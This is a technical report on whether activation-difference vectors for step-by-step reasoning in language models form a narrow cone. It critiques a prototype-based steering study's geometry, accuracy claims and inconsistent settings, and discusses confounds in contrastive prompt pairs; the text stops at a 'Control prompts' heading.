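# Whether the directions for a behaviour in language model activations form a narrow cone, and what clustering activation differences shows

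## Activations, difference vectors and two meanings of "cone"

A large language model predicts text one fragment at a time. To produce each fragment, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the prompt. Researchers can give a model the same question twice, once with a request to reason step by step and once without, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is related in some way to step-by-step reasoning. Adding it to the model's activations while it works on another question can make it reason step by step without being asked.

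Researchers usually average such differences over many questions and keep only the average. This makes more sense the more closely the differences agree in direction. In *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, Kayan and Zhang (2025) sorted the differences for step-by-step reasoning into groups and reported that the groups' averages lay 8 to 22 degrees apart, in a narrow cone around one central axis. Checking this claim takes some geometry and a careful choice of what to compare the angles with.

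### Layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

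Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second part, a small feed-forward network (MLP for short), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to the stream at a middle layer. Because every layer adds to the stream, the vector stays in the total, and the later layers process it along with everything else.

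In this report, an "activation" is the vector in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives Llama 2 7B 3,200 activations, one for each token at each of its 32 layers, and "the activation" for a prompt is one chosen from these. Researchers usually choose a middle layer and the last token, where the model makes its prediction and attention can draw on the whole prompt. Kayan and Zhang used layer 16 of 32, and Braun used layer 13. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) studied the truth or falsehood of simple statements and also found the strongest effects at the last token, but at later layers, 60 to 75 per cent of the way through the model.

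### From a pair of prompts to a steering vector

Take a small arithmetic problem and write it out in the format that Kayan and Zhang used. The first prompt is "Question: A notebook costs $2.50. What do five cost? Let's think step by step. Answer:" and the second is the same with "Let's think step by step." left out. Run the model on both, take the activation at the last token of each, and subtract:

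d_i = h(prompt i with the request) − h(prompt i without it)

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, i numbers the problem, and d_i is the difference vector for that problem, which some papers call an activation delta. Both prompts end in the same token, so the two vectors at that position are identical before the first layer, and any difference between them at layer 16 comes from attention to the earlier text. Part of that difference may be a shift towards reasoning in steps, and part may only reflect the presence of the extra sentence.

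Suppose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. If the notebook problem gives (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) with the request and (1.0, 0.8, 0.7) without it, its difference vector is (1.0, 0.2, −0.2). If a second problem, about trains, has the difference vector (1.0, −0.4, 0.2), the average of the two is (1.0, −0.1, 0.0). The average over all the problems is called the difference-of-means vector, because subtracting the average activation without the request from the average activation with it gives the same result. Braun describes both methods.

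Since averaging and subtracting can be done in either order, the average doesn't need matched pairs. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had none in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. To get a vector for backtracking, where a model drops one approach and tries another, they averaged activations over the passages in which models backtracked and subtracted the average over their whole dataset. This gives a single direction but no individual differences, which are what we need to look for a cone. Pairing is essential for those, as Braun points out. Subtracting the activations for the plain notebook prompt from those for the step-by-step train prompt gives a vector that is partly about notebooks and trains. Shuffling all the pairs this way leaves the average unchanged but can scatter the individual vectors around it.

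Steering adds a vector v to the activation h while the model runs:

h_steered = h + α·v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Braun adds the vector at every step of generation, while Kayan and Zhang add it only at the first output token. Venhoff and colleagues made small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, backtrack more by adding the backtracking vector and less by subtracting it. Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. For a vector r of length 1, it replaces h with h − (r·h)r, which has no component along r. Yu and colleagues use both operations to test whether a direction carries truthfulness. If it does, adding it should flip the model's answer about a false statement from "No" to "Yes", and ablating it should flip the answer about a true statement from "Yes" to "No".

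In the toy example, using the average difference vector in place of a problem's own introduces a small error. Adding the notebook problem's own difference vector to (1.0, 0.8, 0.7) gives exactly (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), the activation with the request, while adding the average gives (2.0, 0.7, 0.7). There would be no error if every problem had the same difference vector, and the errors get larger as the vectors spread out around their average. Whether an error of a given size harms the model's answers is a separate, empirical question.

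### Angles in 4,096 dimensions

The standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and sums the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths, so that only direction counts. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For the two toy difference vectors it is about 0.77, an angle of 39 degrees. Cosines near 1 can be a little misleading, because the cosine changes little while the angle is small. An angle of 8 degrees has a cosine of 0.99, and an angle of 22 degrees, nearly three times as wide, still has a cosine of 0.93.

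Intuition from ordinary space is a poor guide to whether such numbers are large. Two random directions in three dimensions are quite often within 45 degrees of each other, but in 4,096 dimensions they essentially never are. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a unit vector in the second direction. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/4,096. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Its distribution is close to normal, a result that *Asymptotic Distribution of Coordinates on High Dimensional Spheres* (Spruill) makes precise. So about 99.7 per cent of random pairs have cosines between −0.047 and 0.047, which puts them within three degrees of a right angle. *Distributions of Angles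 in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) calls it folklore that random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and works out the exact distributions of the angles.

Two directions 20 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.94, which is sixty standard deviations above the mean for random directions. The chance that two random directions would be this close is below one in 10^1,900, so a significance test is unnecessary.

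But chance is rarely the right comparison. Chance alone produces cosines near zero, so finding one proves little. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, reported that concepts which can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, have vectors at right angles, under a measure of angle they had devised for the purpose. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that this result was weakened by the later observation that even random concepts can have vectors nearly at right angles in so many dimensions. A cosine near 1 does rule out chance, but it leaves other explanations open. Every difference vector in the reasoning example comes from inserting the same sentence at the same place, and activations already tend to crowd into a few directions (anisotropy).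 Either fact might make the vectors similar even if reasoning played no part. A fairer comparison would be with the differences produced by inserting an irrelevant sentence in the same place.

### Two kinds of cone

The word "cone" does two jobs in this literature, and it is easy to run them together.

A narrow cone is a set of vectors that all lie within a small angle of one line, their shared axis. For example, the vectors (1, 0.2, 0), (1, −0.1, 0.17) and (1, −0.1, −0.17) have their mean, (1, 0, 0), as an axis. Each vector lies about 11 degrees from the axis and between 19 and 20 degrees from the other two vectors. The phrase "a 20-degree cone" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the angle is between a vector and the axis or between two vectors.

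A concept cone is built from a few basis directions that each produce the same behaviour. It contains every combination of them without negative weights, that is, all λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … with every λ at least 0, except the zero vector. Yu and colleagues took this construction from earlier work on how models refuse harmful requests and applied it to truthfulness, with basis directions at right angles to one another. If the basis directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the cone is the quarter-plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is 53 degrees from the first basis direction and 37 from the second, but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). Such cones are wide rather than narrow. With five basis directions at right angles, even the direction in the exact middle is 63 degrees from each of them. The vectors in a concept cone are grouped by their effect, since adding any of them to the activations should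 push the behaviour the same way.

The two kinds of cone require different evidence. Researchers find a narrow cone by recording activations under pairs of prompts and measuring the angles between the difference vectors, without changing the model's computation. Finding a concept cone requires intervening on the activations and observing the output. A model's difference vectors could all lie within 10 degrees of one axis while a direction at right angles to that axis had the same effect when added. Ordinary prompts might never move the activations in that direction. A wide concept cone also doesn't show where in the cone, if anywhere, ordinary prompts move the activations. So a wide concept cone for a behaviour doesn't refute a narrow cone of difference vectors for the same behaviour.

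### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the concepts a model uses, while the weak form covers only some.

Park and colleagues distinguish three things people mean by "linear representation". The first is that the differences between matched pairs ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") all lie along a common line. The second is that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. The narrow-cone question concerns the first. In their formal definition, two contexts that differ only in one concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", must have a difference vector in Cone(v),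 the set of all positive multiples of a single vector v. This cone has no width, so any two difference vectors for the concept would be exactly parallel, with a cosine of 1.

Real difference vectors won't meet that standard, and most people who invoke the hypothesis ask for less. *Beyond Fixed Directions (2026)* describes the expectation as approximately one direction per property, with the activation's projection on that direction rising or falling steadily with the property. The difference vectors would then form a narrow cone. A wide scatter would count against a single direction only if the prompts in each pair differ in just the one concept. A request to think step by step probably changes more than one thing about the answer.

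The angles themselves also pose a difficulty. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch or skew the activation space at a model's final layer and adjust the vectors for output words to compensate, leaving every prediction unchanged. Parallel vectors remain parallel under any such change, but other angles can change. For example, stretching the second coordinate fivefold turns (1, 0.2, 0), which is 11 degrees from the axis (1, 0, 0), into (1, 1, 0), which is 45 degrees from it. Their proof concerns only the final layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying such results to the middle layers, where most difference vectors come from. Still, the version of the hypothesis being tested matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action (2026)* treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If a space and its stretched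 copy count as the same, "exactly parallel" can describe a set of difference vectors, but "within 20 degrees" cannot.

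## The study that reported a narrow cone for step-by-step reasoning

Kayan and Zhang found the cone while trying to improve steering. Steering with a difference-of-means vector treats the variation between questions as noise. They suspected that this variation was useful, because a ratio problem and a chess puzzle may need different kinds of reasoning, which a single average would blur together. So they built a new steering vector for each question from the averages of several clusters of difference vectors. But these averages point in nearly the same direction, which leaves little of the difference in direction that the method was meant to preserve.

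### Questions, prompts and clusters

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model Meta released in April 2024. Kayan and Zhang computed its difference vectors at layer 16 from pairs like the two notebook prompts. One prompt in each pair included a request to think step by step, and the other was neutral. They used a third prompt only for testing, with the instruction "Answer immediately, without elaboration."

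Kayan and Zhang computed the difference vectors from three sources of questions. They used all 7,470 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 10,000 from AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The other 3,601 training questions came from five tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests: finding a checkmate in one move, answering physics questions, rhyming, working out the timing of events, and counting the points where shapes intersect. Only 38 of these questions were about physics. Because some of the BIG-Bench tasks are very hard for a small model, Kayan and Zhang also ran them on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

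Kayan and Zhang grouped the difference vectors with k-means. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns k clusters whether or not the data contain real groups. To choose k, they used the elbow method. They ran the algorithm for several values of k, plotted how far the vectors lay from their centres, and picked the value where the curve bent. This gave nine clusters for GSM8K, eight for AQuA-RAT and four for BIG-Bench.

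### What the angles measure

The angles of 8 to 22 degrees are between pairs of cluster centres. The angles between the centres and their shared axis are smaller. If nine centres all lay 22 degrees from one another, each would be less than 15 degrees from their axis. Kayan and Zhang interpret the axis as the move from direct answering to step-by-step reasoning, and the clusters as variations on that move.

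Besides the effect of the shared prompt sentence, averaging may have made the angles between cluster centres smaller. A GSM8K cluster holds about 830 difference vectors on average, and averaging them cancels much of what varies from question to question. The individual vectors could therefore be far more spread out than the centres.

The lengths of the model's answers also make it hard to see how the shared axis could be the switch from direct answering to step-by-step reasoning. On GSM8K, the unsteered model wrote 182 tokens on average when asked to think step by step, 155 with the neutral prompt, and 7 when told to answer immediately. On AQuA-RAT, the averages were 276, 287 and 10. Llama-3-Instruct writes out its working on maths problems without being asked, so the difference vectors compare two prompts that both lead to step-by-step reasoning. Subtracting the activations for "Answer immediately"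 would have been a better way to look for the switch, although the inserted wording would still need a control.

### From cluster centres to a steering vector

The projection of a vector h on a vector p is the part of h that lies along p. Kayan and Zhang project the activation for a new question on every cluster centre and add up the results:

s(h) = Σᵢ (h·pᵢ / |pᵢ|²) pᵢ

h_steered = h + α·s(h)

Here p₁ to p_k are the cluster centres, which the paper calls prototypes, and α sets the strength. The rule sums over all the prototypes, although some passages describe the method as selecting only the most relevant one. A question that resembles one cluster more than the others is meant to get a steering vector that leans towards that cluster's centre.

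They also tested whether the method works through the direction of the prototypes or their length. They shrank every prototype to length 1, from an average of 4.51, saw no change in accuracy in any condition, and took this as evidence for "directional guidance rather than magnitude scaling." But projection on a vector depends only on the line the vector lies along. If p becomes t·p, the formula above gains a factor of t² in both the numerator and the denominator, and these cancel. The steering vectors were therefore identical before and after the change, apart from rounding, so the test cannot show whether direction or length matters.

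The sum of the k cluster centres is in general equal to k times the overall mean only if the clusters are equal in size, because the overall mean weights each centre by the number of vectors in its cluster, while the sum counts all centres equally. The prototypes and the difference-of-means vector therefore don't have the same axis by definition. In a narrow cone, though, the difference is small. For example, if two centres of equal length lie 20 degrees apart and one cluster contains 90 per cent of the vectors, the overall mean is 2 degrees from the larger cluster's centre and the sum is 10 degrees from it, so the two axes differ by 8 degrees.

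### Why the sum of projections nearly always points along the axis

Start with two centres of length 1 in a plane, separated by an angle whose cosine is c. Put the first coordinate along the line midway between them, which is their axis. For an activation (x, y), the sum of the two projections is

((1 + c)·x, (1 − c)·y)

At 20 degrees, c is 0.94, so the rule multiplies the component along the axis by 1.94 and the component perpendicular to it by 0.06. An activation of (1, 1) is 45 degrees from the axis, but the rule turns it into a steering vector of (1.94, 0.06), which is less than 2 degrees from the axis.

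More centres make the effect stronger. Suppose there are nine unit centres, u₁ to u₉, and every pair has cosine c. Each centre's dot product with their sum S is 1 + 8c, so applying the rule to S gives (1 + 8c)S. The difference between two centres, u₁ − u₂, has dot product 1 − c with u₁, −(1 − c) with u₂ and zero with the other seven, so applying the rule to it gives (1 − c)(u₁ − u₂). Such differences span all the off-axis directions that the nine centres can reach, and the rule removes any component in the remaining 4,087 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. So it multiplies the axis component by 1 + 8c and those off-axis components by 1 − c. For k centres, the axis multiplier is 1 + (k − 1)c.

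The ratio between the two multipliers depends on the number of clusters and the angle between their centres:

| Clusters | 8 degrees apart | 15 degrees apart | 22 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (GSM8K) | 917 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 116 to 1 |
| 8 (AQuA-RAT) | 815 to 1 | 228 to 1 | 103 to 1 |
| 4 (BIG-Bench) | 408 to 1 | 114 to 1 | 52 to 1 |

If an activation had no special relation to the nine centres, its off-axis part across those eight directions would be about 2.8 times as long as its typical axis part. With centres 15 degrees apart, its steering vector would lie about 0.6 degrees from the axis. The off-axis part has to be 45 times as long as the axis part to tilt the steering vector by 10 degrees. That usually means the axis part is close to zero, which makes the steering vector close to zero too.

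The real centres were not all the same distance apart, so these numbers are approximate. A cruder argument works for unequal angles. For nine unit vectors, the multipliers in the nine directions they span always add up to nine. If no two centres are more than 22 degrees apart, the largest multiplier is at least 8.4, which leaves less than 0.6 for the other eight directions combined. Even if one off-axis direction had all of that, the ratio would still be at least 14 to 1.

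So if a is the unit vector along the axis, the rule comes down to

s(h) ≈ (1 + 8c)(a·h)·a

This is close to difference-of-means steering with a strength that depends on the input, and the approximation improves as the cone narrows. Kayan and Zhang's geometric finding therefore weakens their explanation of why the method works. If the prototypes are within 22 degrees of one another, adding up projections on them can hardly produce different directions for different questions.

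The projection rule also sets the steering strength oddly, because it magnifies whatever component the activation already has along the axis. With α at 1 and centres 15 degrees apart, it makes that component about 9.7 times as large. If the component is negative, it becomes more negative by the same factor, and the model moves away from the step-by-step side. Difference-of-means steering, by contrast, always pushes towards the activations under the step-by-step prompt.

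### Accuracy

The largest gain came on GSM8K when the model was told to answer immediately. Accuracy on the 1,319 test problems rose from 11.6 to 21.1 per cent, while the answers stayed under seven tokens on average. Kayan and Zhang regard this as their core finding because the steered model solved more problems without writing out any working. The gain is more than six standard errors, too large to be sampling noise. It is less clear whether the gain comes from stronger hidden reasoning, since steering might, for example, make the first token more likely to begin an answer that the scoring accepts.

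With the other two prompts, GSM8K accuracies ranged from about 71 to 78 per cent. Meta reported 79.6 per cent for the same model without steering, with eight worked examples in the prompt. On AQuA-RAT, with the instruction to answer immediately, accuracy rose from 29.5 to 31.5 per cent, a gain of five of the 254 test questions.

The BIG-Bench results are much weaker. Each cell below gives the percentage correct without steering, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points with difference-of-means steering and then with prototype steering. The task names include the reported number of test questions. The table leaves out Physics Questions. Both models scored zero on its 16 test questions, except that the large model reached 6.2 per cent with either kind of steering when told to answer immediately.

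| Model and task | Step-by-step prompt | Neutral prompt | Answer immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Checkmate-in-One (699) | 0.2 (+0.4, +0.4) | 0.2 (0, −0.2) | 0.2 (−0.2, 0) |
| 8B, Rhyming (190) | 23.7 (+2.1, +1.0) | 23.7 (+2.1, 0) | 24.2 (+0.5, +0.5) |
| 8B, Temporal Sequences (200) | 59.5 (−9.0, +0.5) | 57.0 (−6.5, +1.5) | 60.0 (−9.5, −0.5) |
| 8B, Intersect Geometry (1,000) | 34.6 (+4.2, +0.8) | 34.3 (+2.3, +7.5) | 31.2 (+5.0, +1.0) |
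| 70B, Checkmate-in-One (699) | 9.8 (−3.0, +0.6) | 7.0 (+0.8, +0.8) | 14.8 (−4.0, +1.0) |
| 70B, Rhyming (190) | 23.7 (−9.5, +2.1) | 22.6 (−6.8, 0) | 26.8 (−1.5, −1.0) |
| 70B, Temporal Sequences (200) | 98.5 (−1.5, 0) | 98.5 (−1.0, 0) | 98.5 (−1.0, 0) |
| 70B, Intersect Geometry (1,000) | 38.4 (−1.0, 0) | 37.6 (+2.4, −0.4) | 41.4 (−1.2, −0.8) |

Kayan and Zhang describe the improvements as consistent across all three benchmarks. On BIG-Bench, prototype steering beat no steering in 13 of the 30 comparisons, made no difference in 12 and did worse in 5. Only three gains exceeded two percentage points. One was on Physics Questions, where the score of 6.2 per cent represents one correct answer out of 16, and difference-of-means steering reached the same score. Another was a gain of 2.1 points on Rhyming, or four questions. The third was substantial, a rise from 34.3 to 41.8 per cent on the geometry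 task with the neutral prompt, but difference-of-means steering did better than prototype steering on that task with the other two prompts.

On the small model, prototype steering beat difference-of-means steering in five comparisons, lost in five and tied in five. On the large model, it won ten and lost one. But difference-of-means steering reduced the large model's accuracy below the unsteered level in 10 of 15 comparisons, by as much as 9.5 points, while prototype steering stayed within about two points of that level everywhere except on that one physics question. The same thing happened with the small model on Temporal Sequences. Steering along the same axis, but less strongly, would produce this pattern.

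Prototype steering shortened the average GSM8K answer from 182 tokens to 90 under the step-by-step prompt and from 155 to 126 under the neutral prompt, while difference-of-means steering barely changed either length. This is puzzling, because strengthening a push towards written-out reasoning would more naturally lengthen answers. A negative component along the axis could explain the shortening, since the projection rule would then push in the opposite direction from difference-of-means steering. Recording the sign of a·h for each question would show whether this is the cause.

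### Settings that do not match

Several details of the study conflict with one another, and some of them affect how much weight the accuracies can bear.

The most important discrepancy is in the steering strength, α. In the text, Kayan and Zhang hold α at 1.0 for all datasets and prompts, to allow a comparison with difference-of-means steering without tuning. In their table of settings, α is 10 for both maths datasets under the instruction to answer immediately, 7 for AQuA-RAT under the neutral prompt, and 1 elsewhere. The headline GSM8K result used a strength of 1 according to the text, but 10 according to the table. The text also gives layer 16 for all experiments, while the table gives layer 15 for BIG-Bench.

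The text also describes greedy decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest token, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, but a table lists random sampling at temperature 0.7 and a limit of 4,096. The reported answer lengths fit the table's limit better, at least for AQuA-RAT. Unsteered answers under the neutral prompt averaged 287 tokens with a standard deviation of 493. If every answer had stayed within 512 tokens, the standard deviation could not have been above 254 with that average, so some answers must have run well past 512. If the model was also sampling at random, small differences between methods mean even less, because a second run of the same method would give a slightly different accuracy.

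The paper also contains smaller errors. The summary table for the immediate-answer prompt combines the 8B model's maths results with the 70B model's BIG-Bench results. It also shows accuracy on Temporal Sequences falling from 98.5 to 95.8 per cent but lists the change as zero, and the full table has 98.5 both times. All the chess accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 test questions. With 699 questions, no whole number of correct answers rounds to 0.2 per cent. Kayan and Zhang describe the steered AQuA-RAT answers as slightly longer on average, but the accompanying table shows they are shorter. These errors don't affect the angles between the cluster centres, but they make the smaller accuracy differences hard to rely on.

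### Separating strength from direction

Prototype steering differs from difference-of-means steering in two ways. It can change the direction from question to question, and it does change the strength. A fair test would vary these separately:

| | Same strength for every question | Strength computed for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction for every question | difference-of-means steering | the missing control |
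| Direction computed for each question | prototype directions at a fixed length | prototype steering |

The study lacks an easy control, which would replace each question's prototype steering vector with one of the same length that lies exactly along the axis, pointing forwards or backwards as the original did. If accuracy stayed the same, the clusters would have added nothing by changing the direction of steering. The algebra implies that the two vectors would usually be within a degree of each other, so accuracy probably wouldn't change much.

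The comparison with difference-of-means steering also needs equal average strength, which using the same α does not ensure. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that activations vary so much in length between layers and models that the effect of a fixed α can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. It instead sets the added vector's length as a fraction of the activation's own length. In Kayan and Zhang's study, the mismatch arises within a single layer. With nine equal clusters 15 degrees apart and α at 1, difference-of-means steering adds a vector of length 4.4 to every activation, while prototype steering adds 8.7 times the activation's component along the axis. The two amounts are equal only when the size of that component is about 0.5.

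In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared six steering methods on seven models, using the same direction for all six. To match the methods that have a single global strength, they searched for the setting at which the steered activations had, on average, a chosen cosine with that direction. The matched methods still behaved differently. One added a fixed vector and then restored the activation's original length, and another turned every activation towards the direction by the same angle. At high strengths, turning damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text much more. Both methods kept the activations' lengths unchanged, so they differed in how strongly they steered each token. Two methods can therefore share a direction and an average strength and still give different results. Kayan and Zhang attribute this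 kind of difference to their prototypes.

Other work has obtained large gains by varying only the steering strength. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte found that a steering prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens of a response and hardly at all at others. They trained a rule that adds a single direction with a strength computed from the current activation, and it outperformed existing activation steering methods on three benchmarks. Their strength varies from token to token within an answer, though. Kayan and Zhang intervene only at the first output token, so the strength in their method can vary only between questions.

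The closest relative is the method of Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. They replace h with

h + (w·h + b)·d

where d is a fixed direction and w and b are learned from ten example answers per task. Set d to the axis a, w to α(1 + 8c)·a and b to zero, and the result is Kayan and Zhang's rule in its approximate form. On GSM8K, where the goal was to make models reason step by step without being asked, this raised average accuracy over four models from 42 per cent with a constant strength to 76 per cent, using the same directions. The average hides a lot of variation, with standard deviations above 30 points across the models.

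Hsu and colleagues also replaced the original directions with random ones. At constant strength, the random directions were nearly useless. With learned, input-dependent strengths, they were competitive with the original directions on six of eleven tasks, including GSM8K, but still worse on average. So an improvement in maths accuracy from input-dependent steering doesn't show that the direction has anything to do with reasoning.

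This evidence doesn't prove that strength explains Kayan and Zhang's results. Hsu and colleagues trained their strengths and intervened at every layer and token, while Kayan and Zhang's strengths come from the projection. Varying the strength also doesn't always help. An earlier method that scales steering with a learned gate did about as well as constant steering, or worse, in the same experiments. Strength is still the leading explanation, because directions within a narrow cone differ so little that they are unlikely to explain the results.

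### What the clusters contain

Kayan and Zhang interpret the clusters as reasoning strategies. To check this, they gave GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 questions from each cluster and asked them to name and explain the group, without telling them anything about the method. For one GSM8K cluster, the three models gave the labels "Financial Arithmetic Problems", "Rate, Cost, and Profit" and "Cost Analysis". These labels agree well, but they name a subject rather than a strategy. Other labels refer to ratios, units, percentages or the complexity of the question, and very few describe a way of solving the problems.

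The models were given the questions but not the solutions, so they could hardly have named the clusters by anything but the type of problem. Their labels also agree only in part. GPT-4.5 labelled one cluster "Ratio and Comparative Age Problems", Gemini labelled it "Logical Deduction Puzzles", and Claude labelled it "Fraction and Percentage Problems", while GPT-4.5 gave almost the same fraction-and-percentage label to a different cluster. Labels as broad as "Multi-step Arithmetic Problems" would fit a random handful of GSM8K questions. Asking the models to label random groups of questions as well would show how informative the labels are.

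The BIG-Bench clusters are the clearest case. The four groups match four of the five tasks (rhymes, intersecting shapes, chess puzzles and scheduling problems), and all three models describe most of them in nearly the same words. The fifth task, physics, had only 38 training questions and no cluster of its own. So subtraction does not remove everything specific to the question, and the difference vectors retain enough information to group the questions by task. But the tasks differ in vocabulary, layout and answer format as well as in the reasoning they need, and any of these differences could have separated them.

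Difficulty is another candidate, because many of the maths labels contain words like "complex", "basic" and "straightforward". *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe, trained on the last-token activations of olympiad-style problems, that sorts new problems by difficulty and places GSM8K at the easy end. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Kayan and Zhang's model. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the best positions for reading difficulty on GSM8K were also among the last few tokens of the prompt. Steering a maths model towards "easier" along such a direction improved its accuracy at every level of difficulty, so a direction can raise accuracy without representing a particular strategy. But both studies probed activations rather than difference vectors, and subtraction would cancel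 the difficulty signal if it were the same under both prompts.

Kayan and Zhang's reading has some merit. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question, so subtracting their activations leaves the effect of the added request on that question. If the effect differs between ratio problems and chess puzzles, that could be because the model prepares to reason about them differently. Question type would then match strategy, and labels for one would also serve as labels for the other. But the same clusters would appear if the effect of the added request merely depended on the question's topic or length.

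To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could take questions of a single type that can be solved in two ways, such as by setting up an equation or by working backwards from the answer. They could steer the model with one cluster's centre and then another's, at equal strength, and compare the solutions. If the centres stand for strategies, the choice of centre should change which method the model uses. Because the centres are at most 22 degrees apart, most of each steering vector would lie along the direction they share, so the part that differs would need a large effect for its size.

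## Collecting difference vectors without building in a shared direction

Kayan and Zhang added the same kind of request to every question. A constant phrase can produce a narrow cone on its own, whatever it asks for. Suppose the phrase contributes the same vector c, of length 3, to every difference vector. The rest of each difference vector is a part eᵢ of length 1 that belongs to one question only, at right angles to c and to every other question's part. Then for any two questions i and j,

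dᵢ·dⱼ = |c|² = 9

|dᵢ|² = |c|² + |eᵢ|² = 10

and the cosine is 9/10, an angle of 26 degrees. Without c, the cosine is 0.

The vector c could come from the wording of the prompts, the model's switch to step-by-step reasoning, or a mixture, and the angles alone can't distinguish these. If c = b + w, with a behaviour part b at right angles to a wording part w, then every split with |b|² + |w|² = 9 gives the same cosine of 0.9, even if c is all behaviour or all wording. To tell the two parts apart, we need prompts in which wording and behaviour vary separately.

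### What the two prompts differ in

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also describes taking the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their average. In the example above, both methods return c (provided the principal component is computed without subtracting the mean), so neither separates wording from behaviour.

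Pairs often differ in more than the intended concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among these other differences. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These prompts differ in medium and audience as well as formality. If every formal prompt asked for an email and every informal one for a text message, the difference vectors would point in similar directions partly because of the medium.

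Answer labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the model's errors fall mostly in one class, subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes largely captures the difference between the labels. The resulting vector pushes the model towards a label instead of towards better reasoning. Using the first principal component didn't help, and accuracy on the entailment questions fell to 44.2 per cent. The proposed remedies include balancing the classes among successes and failures, and swapping the labels in the template.

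A shared template removes differences in layout. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses one for both prompts in each of about 50 pairs per behaviour, then recomputes the individual differences and compares their mean with the stored direction. This check catches mistakes in the code, but a direction that reflected only differences in wording would still pass. The study also requires its test prompts to give a behaviour the chance to appear without naming it. Applying that rule to the pairs would be more useful here, because naming the behaviour in one prompt of every pair adds the same word to every difference.

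### Which token, which layer, and how much of the answer

The identity of the last token cancels out of the difference when both prompts end in "Answer:", but not when they end in different answers, such as "(A" and "(B". Suppose A matches the behaviour in half of the questions and B in the other half. The letter then adds a vector to half of the differences and subtracts the same vector from the rest. This vector cancels in the average, so it doesn't appear in the steering vector, but it splits the individual differences into two opposed groups that a clustering algorithm will easily find.

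The choice of layer can also build in a shared direction. Braun notes that early layers capture more of a text's syntax and local meaning, so the wording of a constant phrase probably affects the difference vectors more there. Late layers are closer to the next-token prediction. If a request makes nearly every answer begin with "First", late difference vectors may share a direction for that word. Middle layers are a compromise. Repeating the measurement at several layers takes little extra compute, because one run of the model produces the activations for all of them.

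Researchers can also average activations over the model's whole response, but the average then reflects everything in the response, including its length, line breaks and numbered steps. Averaging can also narrow the cone. Suppose the behaviour shifts every token's activation by the same vector of length 1, and each token adds an independent part of length 3. Two difference vectors, each read at a single token, have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Averaging over 100 tokens shrinks the independent part to 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.92, which reduces the angle between the vectors from 84 degrees to 23. The true effect would be smaller because tokens in one answer share a subject and so aren't independent.

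In some models, averaging has the opposite effect. *Lost in State Space* (2026) concerns Mamba, a non-transformer language model that carries a running state from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, from cats to quantum mechanics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. The same model's outputs, averaged over the tokens of each sentence, had an average cosine of 0.45. These are activations, not difference vectors, but they show that the same sentences in the same model can appear nearly parallel or widely spread, depending on which activations are measured.

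### Control prompts

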